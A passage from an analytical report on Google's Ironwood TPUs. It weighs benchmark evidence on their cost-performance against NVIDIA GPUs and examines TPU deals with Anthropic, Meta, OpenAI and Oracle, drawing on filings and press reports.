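| Qwen3.5 397B | FP8 | Ahead of GB300 in FP8 at every speed; about level with GB300 in FP4 |
| GLM-5.2 | FP8 | 1.2 to 2.7 times B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X in FP8; behind NVIDIA in FP4 |
| Kimi K3 | 4-bit | 1.15 to 2.5 times GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X; competitive with GB300 NVL72 |
| Muse Spark Open | 4-bit | Competitive with GPUs |

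On Qwen3.5, at least, Ironwood no longer showed its September weakness, although the workload was different. NVIDIA responded with a new FP4 submission for the GB300. Shan and colleagues reported that Ironwood in FP8 still did better per dollar over most of the curve, by a factor of 1.64, although elsewhere in the same article they described the two as at parity. They expected that NVIDIA could retake a slight lead in FP4 with more work. By the end of November, *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) described TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 as competitive with the GB300 on cost per token, and sometimes cheaper.

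### How far the results carry over to other models

Google chose the model for the September preview and put hundreds of engineering hours into it. Ibarra and colleagues list some changes made explicitly for InferenceX, including a set for runs with only four requests at a time that raised throughput by 13 percent. Among the more general changes, faster handling of the tokens sent to each expert added 12 percent, and a better way of combining results from different chips added 8.5 percent with 256 requests in progress. NVIDIA also tunes its software for popular models, so tuning alone does not make the test unfair, but a customer with a less familiar model should not expect the same result straight away.

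Google says it divided the model into independent building blocks so that it could reuse the optimizations. The November results on three more models partly support this. However, two of the four submissions came from RadixArk and Inferact, outside companies that develop SGLang and vLLM and work with Google on TPU support, so they are not disinterested customers trying the chip for the first time.

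Some models may remain a poor fit for TPUs. In the interview that 龙 reported, Patel called the TPU an excellent chip but said it runs DeepSeek's models badly because DeepSeek shaped their experts for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. He said most leading open models come from companies that design them for GPUs, which he thinks protects NVIDIA more than CUDA does. Anthropic's models, he said, have a denser structure that suits TPUs better. A benchmark that starts with the models easiest to adapt will therefore tend to overstate how well Ironwood runs open models in general.

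The September test also used random text, with nothing shared between requests. Real services often receive the same long instructions or conversation history repeatedly, and how well a system stores and reuses them affects its cost. AgentX tests this reuse, so the November results are more relevant to coding agents. The September software was in private beta, so outsiders could not repeat the test until Google released TorchTPU in October.

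### Tests by others

MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks from outside SemiAnalysis, provides a check on performance but not on cost. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a target accuracy. Google (2026) published ten results in the round of 16 November 2026, on Ironwood and on NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell GPUs, which it also rents out. Schilling (2026) reported in *MLPerf Training v6.1*, for the German site Hardwareluxx, that NVIDIA scaled to 10,240 GPUs and Google kept pace.

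In NVIDIA's account, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, Koparkar (2026) wrote that NVIDIA won every training benchmark and was the only company whose platform had results on all of them. But its entries included the newer Rubin generation, so the results do not settle how Ironwood compares with Blackwell. Training times also cannot confirm Patel and colleagues' 52 percent, which depends on prices. They could help with the other half of the formula, MFU, which can be calculated from the time a known number of chips takes to do a known amount of arithmetic.

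In an earlier independent test, in November 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that Trillium, Ironwood's predecessor, delivered about a fifth of the performance per dollar of NVIDIA GPUs. Patel and colleagues rejected the result for two reasons. The test used vLLM, whose TPU version was only a couple of months old, while Google and Anthropic serve their models with their own, better optimized software. It also used Google's list price of $2.70 per chip-hour, and they said no major customer pays close to that.

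Both objections are reasonable, but neither shows that the measurement was wrong. A small company that rented Trillium at list price and ran the public software would have seen roughly the results that Artificial Analysis reported. A discount alone could not have closed the gap, because the price would have had to fall to $0.54. The reply therefore depends mostly on the claim that private software runs much faster, for which Patel and colleagues gave no measurements. The later Ironwood results make it more plausible that poor software was a large part of the problem, but they do not vindicate Trillium itself, which has less than a quarter of Ironwood's memory bandwidth.

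### Did the threat of TPUs save OpenAI 30 percent?

Patel and colleagues also claimed that OpenAI had saved about 30 percent on its entire fleet of NVIDIA hardware before deploying a single TPU. The saving they describe comes from NVIDIA's investments in the AI companies that buy its chips, which they count as a reduction in the cost of the hardware. If a company bought $100 billion of GPUs and NVIDIA invested $30 billion in it, for instance, its net outlay would be $70 billion. In their view, NVIDIA invests in these companies instead of openly cutting prices because lower margins would alarm its shareholders.

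The investment arrangements have been observed, but calling them a saving is an interpretation, because OpenAI gives NVIDIA a stake in return. If NVIDIA pays a fair price for that stake, OpenAI has raised money, but its GPUs cost as much as before. OpenAI saves money only if NVIDIA pays more for the shares than other investors would, or offers terms OpenAI could not get elsewhere.

The role of TPUs is a further inference, because NVIDIA has other reasons to invest in its customers and OpenAI has alternatives to NVIDIA besides TPUs, including AMD's GPUs and a chip of its own. In the 2026 interview, Patel gave a broader motive for NVIDIA's investments in less established AI companies, saying that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants many independent buyers so that a few cloud giants cannot dominate the market.

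Patel and colleagues nevertheless treated the 30 percent as proof of the TPU's strong performance per dollar. Even if the threat of TPUs did win OpenAI better terms, that would show only that NVIDIA took the threat seriously, since a buyer can get concessions by pointing to a rival product that is merely good enough.

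## Who rents and buys TPUs: contracts, filings and press reports

Customers can get TPUs in three ways. Since 2018 they have been able to rent TPUs in Google Cloud, where Google owns and runs the chips. In 2026 Google also began delivering TPU systems to data centers that its customers own or lease. Customers can also rent TPUs from another cloud company, such as Crux AI, a venture backed by the investment firm Blackstone and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

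| Customer or seller | Deal | Route | TPU generation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to one million TPUs, October 2025 | Google Cloud and, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, Anthropic's own sites | Ironwood, according to SemiAnalysis | Company statements, analyst's estimate |
| Anthropic | About 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 | Through Broadcom | "Next-generation" | Company statement, Broadcom filing |
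| Anthropic | Possible further capacity, 2028–2031 | Several suppliers, including Google | Unknown | Anthropic filing |
| Meta | Multi-year rental, February 2026 | Google Cloud | Unknown | Press reports |
| Meta | Two deals near signing, December 2026 | Crux AI and Google Cloud | Unknown | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | Planned purchase | Unknown | Unknown | Press reports |
| Oracle | Rentals to its own customers from 2027 | Another cloud company | TPU 8t and 8i | Oracle's plans |

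### Anthropic's first million TPUs

In October 2025, Anthropic announced plans to use up to one million TPUs, an expansion it valued at tens of billions of dollars and expected to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. Google Cloud (2025) gave the same figures in its own release. Neither company said how many chips Anthropic had firmly ordered.

The companies did not say which generation the deal covered. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, mentioned Ironwood only as part of Google's range. The power figure fits Ironwood, since a million chips drawing just under 1.1 kilowatts each would need about 1.1 gigawatts.

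Both companies presented the deal as an expansion of Anthropic's use of Google Cloud. A month later, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic would rent 600,000 Ironwood chips in Google Cloud for about $42 billion and buy the other 400,000 from Broadcom, in finished racks, for about $10 billion. The two amounts are not comparable per chip, because the rent also covers power, hosting and Google's profit.

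Broadcom normally sells TPUs to Google, but Patel and colleagues described an arrangement in which it sells complete racks directly to Anthropic. Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company, then installs, cables and tests the racks and looks after them on site, so Anthropic does not need its own staff for this. The buildings belong to other companies, including the former Bitcoin miners TeraWulf and Cipher Mining.

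These companies have to borrow to build, and their lenders want evidence that the tenant can pay. A data center lease can run for 15 years or more, while AI chips may earn money for only about five, and Fluidstack is too small to convince lenders that it can pay for that long. Google therefore agreed to pay the rent if Fluidstack could not. The guarantee costs Google nothing unless Fluidstack defaults, and it puts TPUs into buildings that Google did not have to finance. But Google also takes on the risk that Anthropic will be unable to pay, because Fluidstack depends on Anthropic's payments.

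### From buying chips to leasing them

Later evidence suggests that Anthropic leases the chips outside Google Cloud rather than owning them. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a debt deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging. A company created solely for the deal would borrow the money, buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. The reported sites were in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

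The research group Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of TPUs and five Fluidstack data centers. It estimates that roughly $35 billion of this is for these TPU systems, which leaves about $15 billion for the data centers. Broadcom has conditionally agreed to support much of the chip financing if Anthropic stops paying, which protects the lenders who financed the chips much as Google's guarantee protects those who financed the buildings.

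Anthropic's accounts also suggest leasing. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started. A $10 billion purchase of chips in those months would have made its spending on equipment far higher, so either the purchase came later or, more likely, someone else bought the chips and Anthropic rents them.

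Under an approach it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and places them in dedicated facilities that other companies run for it. The first opened in 2026. The phrase "the customer's own data center" describes this arrangement only loosely, because other companies own the chips and the building, although Anthropic controls what the machines do.

### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

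In April 2026, Anthropic announced a larger deal with Google and Broadcom and said that most of the new capacity would be in the United States. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* cited a Broadcom filing for the size of the deal, which is about 3.5 gigawatts through Broadcom, starting in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*, this is in addition to the gigawatt due in 2026, and Broadcom will also design and supply future TPUs for Google through 2031.

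The April announcement promised "next-generation" TPUs. ITPro reported in *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* that it was unclear whether this meant Ironwood or a later chip. Google released its eighth generation later that month, and deliveries under the deal start in 2027, so the phrase more likely refers to the newer chips.

The sums became public in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October in preparation for selling shares to the public. Three amounts concern Google or its chips:

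| Obligation | Amount | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment leases through Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Some defaults make much of the rent due at once |
| Minimum spending with Google Cloud | $114.5 billion, later $121.3 billion | Through July 2033 | Due even if Anthropic uses less; TPU share undisclosed |
| Further TPU capacity | $125–150 billion | Delivery 2028–2031 | An estimate, outside the table of commitments |

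The first amount comes from *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Other reports give a smaller amount from the same prospectus. *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story published by KSL, gives $125.2 billion for a five-year lease of TPU capacity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds that this figure excludes interest.

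The $161.2 billion and $125.2 billion figures differ by $36 billion. The difference could be interest or a separate lease for the chips in the debt deal, which was about the same size. The price per gigawatt favors the second explanation. If the $125.2 billion pays for the 3.5 gigawatts from the April deal, each gigawatt costs about $36 billion. The debt deal would spend about the same amount on slightly more than one gigawatt. This is only an inference from matching numbers, but it is a good reason not to add the two figures together.

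Broadcom also lends to Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) examines the contract, which lets Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of its rent with notes, a form of IOU, instead of cash. The notes carry 9 percent interest a year, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. Each quarter's interest is added to the debt, so at 9 percent, $1 billion of rent paid this way would grow to about $1.3 billion in three years.

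Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its share sale. It also warned investors that some defaults could make a large part of the rent due immediately and at the same time limit its ability to borrow through the notes.

The Google Cloud contract is also strict. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic must make up the difference, with some adjustments, if it spends less than the minimum. It can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. By contrast, Anthropic's agreements with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, for up to $120.5 billion of NVIDIA-based capacity, can be cancelled by either side on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in early 2027.

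A week after the first filing, Anthropic raised the Google minimum to about $121.3 billion, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Adding it Up* that this is about $16.5 billion a year, or 4 percent of Alphabet's revenue. SemiAnalysis's estimate for the 600,000 rented chips is only $8.4 billion a year. The minimum may include later orders and services other than TPUs, so the two figures are compatible, but the filing does not confirm the estimate. An earlier press report had put Anthropic's commitment at $200 billion over five years, but Zinner could not establish whether that figure covered the same agreements.

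The possible $125–150 billion is the least certain of the three amounts. Anthropic said the amount would depend on how much capacity suppliers deliver, how Anthropic deploys it, what it costs and whether certain conditions are met. Google is only one of the suppliers.

### How much Anthropic's orders prove

Orders of this size show that Anthropic can use TPUs for its most important work. They are weaker evidence that TPUs are cheaper or better than NVIDIA's GPUs. In the October 2025 announcement, the praise for the chips' price and performance came from Kurian, whose company sells them, while Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, spoke about the need for more capacity.

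Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power. It also runs its models on NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A company this short of capacity will buy any chip it can use well at an acceptable price, so Anthropic's TPU orders do not mean that it has rejected the alternatives.

Google also finances its customer Anthropic. According to Zinner, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more through 2030 if Anthropic meets conditions that include revenue targets. Some of the money that Anthropic pays for TPUs may therefore have come from Google. NVIDIA also invests in its customers. For both companies, the size of an order from such a customer is weaker evidence about the product than the same order from a buyer with no such ties.

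### Meta: rentals, and a headline about its data centers

In November 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Meta was negotiating to rent TPUs from Google Cloud as early as 2026 and to spend billions of dollars on TPUs for its own data centers from 2027. Some Google Cloud executives reportedly thought that selling TPUs this way could win Google as much as 10 percent of NVIDIA's annual revenue. Reuters repeated The Information's report in *Meta in talks to spend billions on Google’s chips* but could not verify it.

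The rental came first, with press reports in February 2026 that Meta had signed a multi-year deal worth billions of dollars to use TPUs through Google Cloud. By October Meta was running TPUs in production.

It is less clear whether Meta has any TPUs in its own data centers. Tom's Hardware's October headline placed them in "Meta's data centers", but the headline alone is not enough to show this, because a company can run its work on TPUs without having any on its premises. All the Meta deals whose terms the press has reported since the 2025 talks are rentals, and Alphabet did not name the customers when it announced its first deliveries to customers' data centers.

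On 2 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that two more TPU rentals were close to signing, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks. *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the report. Meta would lease about 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux AI for five years and make a separate agreement with Google Cloud. Each deal could be worth tens of billions of dollars, but the terms could still change. Meta, Google and Blackstone declined to comment.

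Crux AI was set up to rent out TPUs, and Blackstone put in $5 billion of equity. ServerNews' *Crux AI будет строить ИИ ЦОД и продавать Google TPU всем желающим* (2026) reported that a former Google executive, Benjamin Treynor Sloss, runs the company and that its development chief, Alan Duong, used to manage data center infrastructure at Meta. The venture lets Google place more TPUs while someone else supplies much of the capital.

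Meta would take 375 of the 500 megawatts that Crux AI plans to offer in 2027. That share would power roughly 345,000 Ironwood chips at the pod's average power per chip, though the reports do not identify the TPU generation. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 reports in *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (2026) that Crux AI has asked its banks to increase a loan from $22 billion to $29 billion because demand was higher than it expected. The lenders' risk depends heavily on Meta if it accounts for most of that demand.

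Meta may not need all this capacity for its own models. It has been exploring a cloud business that would sell its spare computing power, so other companies could end up using some of the TPUs Meta rents, or the GPUs those TPUs free up.

### OpenAI, Oracle and the eighth generation

According to press reports, OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, but neither OpenAI nor Google has confirmed an order. SemiAnalysis claims that the threat of TPUs alone saved OpenAI 30 percent on its NVIDIA fleet. A signed order would be more direct evidence of demand.

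Oracle plans to offer TPUs to its cloud customers in 2027. Like Crux AI, it would rent out Google's chips, but Oracle is an established cloud company that competes with Google Cloud. Google would give up some control over the customer in exchange for reaching companies that already run their software on Oracle's cloud.

Oracle's offer covers both eighth-generation chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Other buyers whose deliveries begin in 2027 will probably get these chips too. If so, Ironwood's test results are a poor guide to what those buyers will receive. For example, TPU 8i supports FP4, which Ironwood does not. Ironwood matters most for the capacity that came online in 2026, including Anthropic's first gigawatt.

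### Alphabet's sales and who gets the chips first

Alphabet began selling TPU hardware only recently. In April 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that Google would consider selling TPUs to AI laboratories, financial trading firms and high-performance computing users. On the second-quarter earnings call in July, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi announced the first deliveries to customers' data centers. Ghoshal (2026) reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Alphabet had begun to record a small amount of revenue from TPU orders and expected more in 2027.

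For the third quarter, Alphabet described TPU sales as a "meaningful contributor" to its cloud growth and counted more than 100 significant TPU customers. It gave no separate revenue figure for those sales. The customer count is also hard to interpret because it presumably includes companies that only rent TPUs.

Alphabet's accounts may also not include all spending on TPUs. When Anthropic leases TPU systems through Broadcom, at least some of the money goes to Broadcom or to the companies that finance the chips. Anthropic has disclosed more about its relationship with Google, because it had to report its large commitments before selling shares. Cape Fear Advisors found that Alphabet's 2026 filings do not name Anthropic and refer only to "a private company".

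Supply limits how fast the business can grow. On the July call, Pichai said Google's first priority was "allocating what we need to compete at the frontier" of AI development. Google would increase TPU sales with demand, as far as supply and the needs of its own models allowed. Google still keeps most of its TPUs, either for its own work or to rent out in Google Cloud.

This policy is awkward for Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. Forlini reported that Anthropic's prospectus lists the risk that its cloud suppliers will "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic Direct is partly a response, because it gives the company capacity outside its competitors' clouds. But when that capacity consists of TPUs, Anthropic still depends on Google to design the chips and on Broadcom to supply them.
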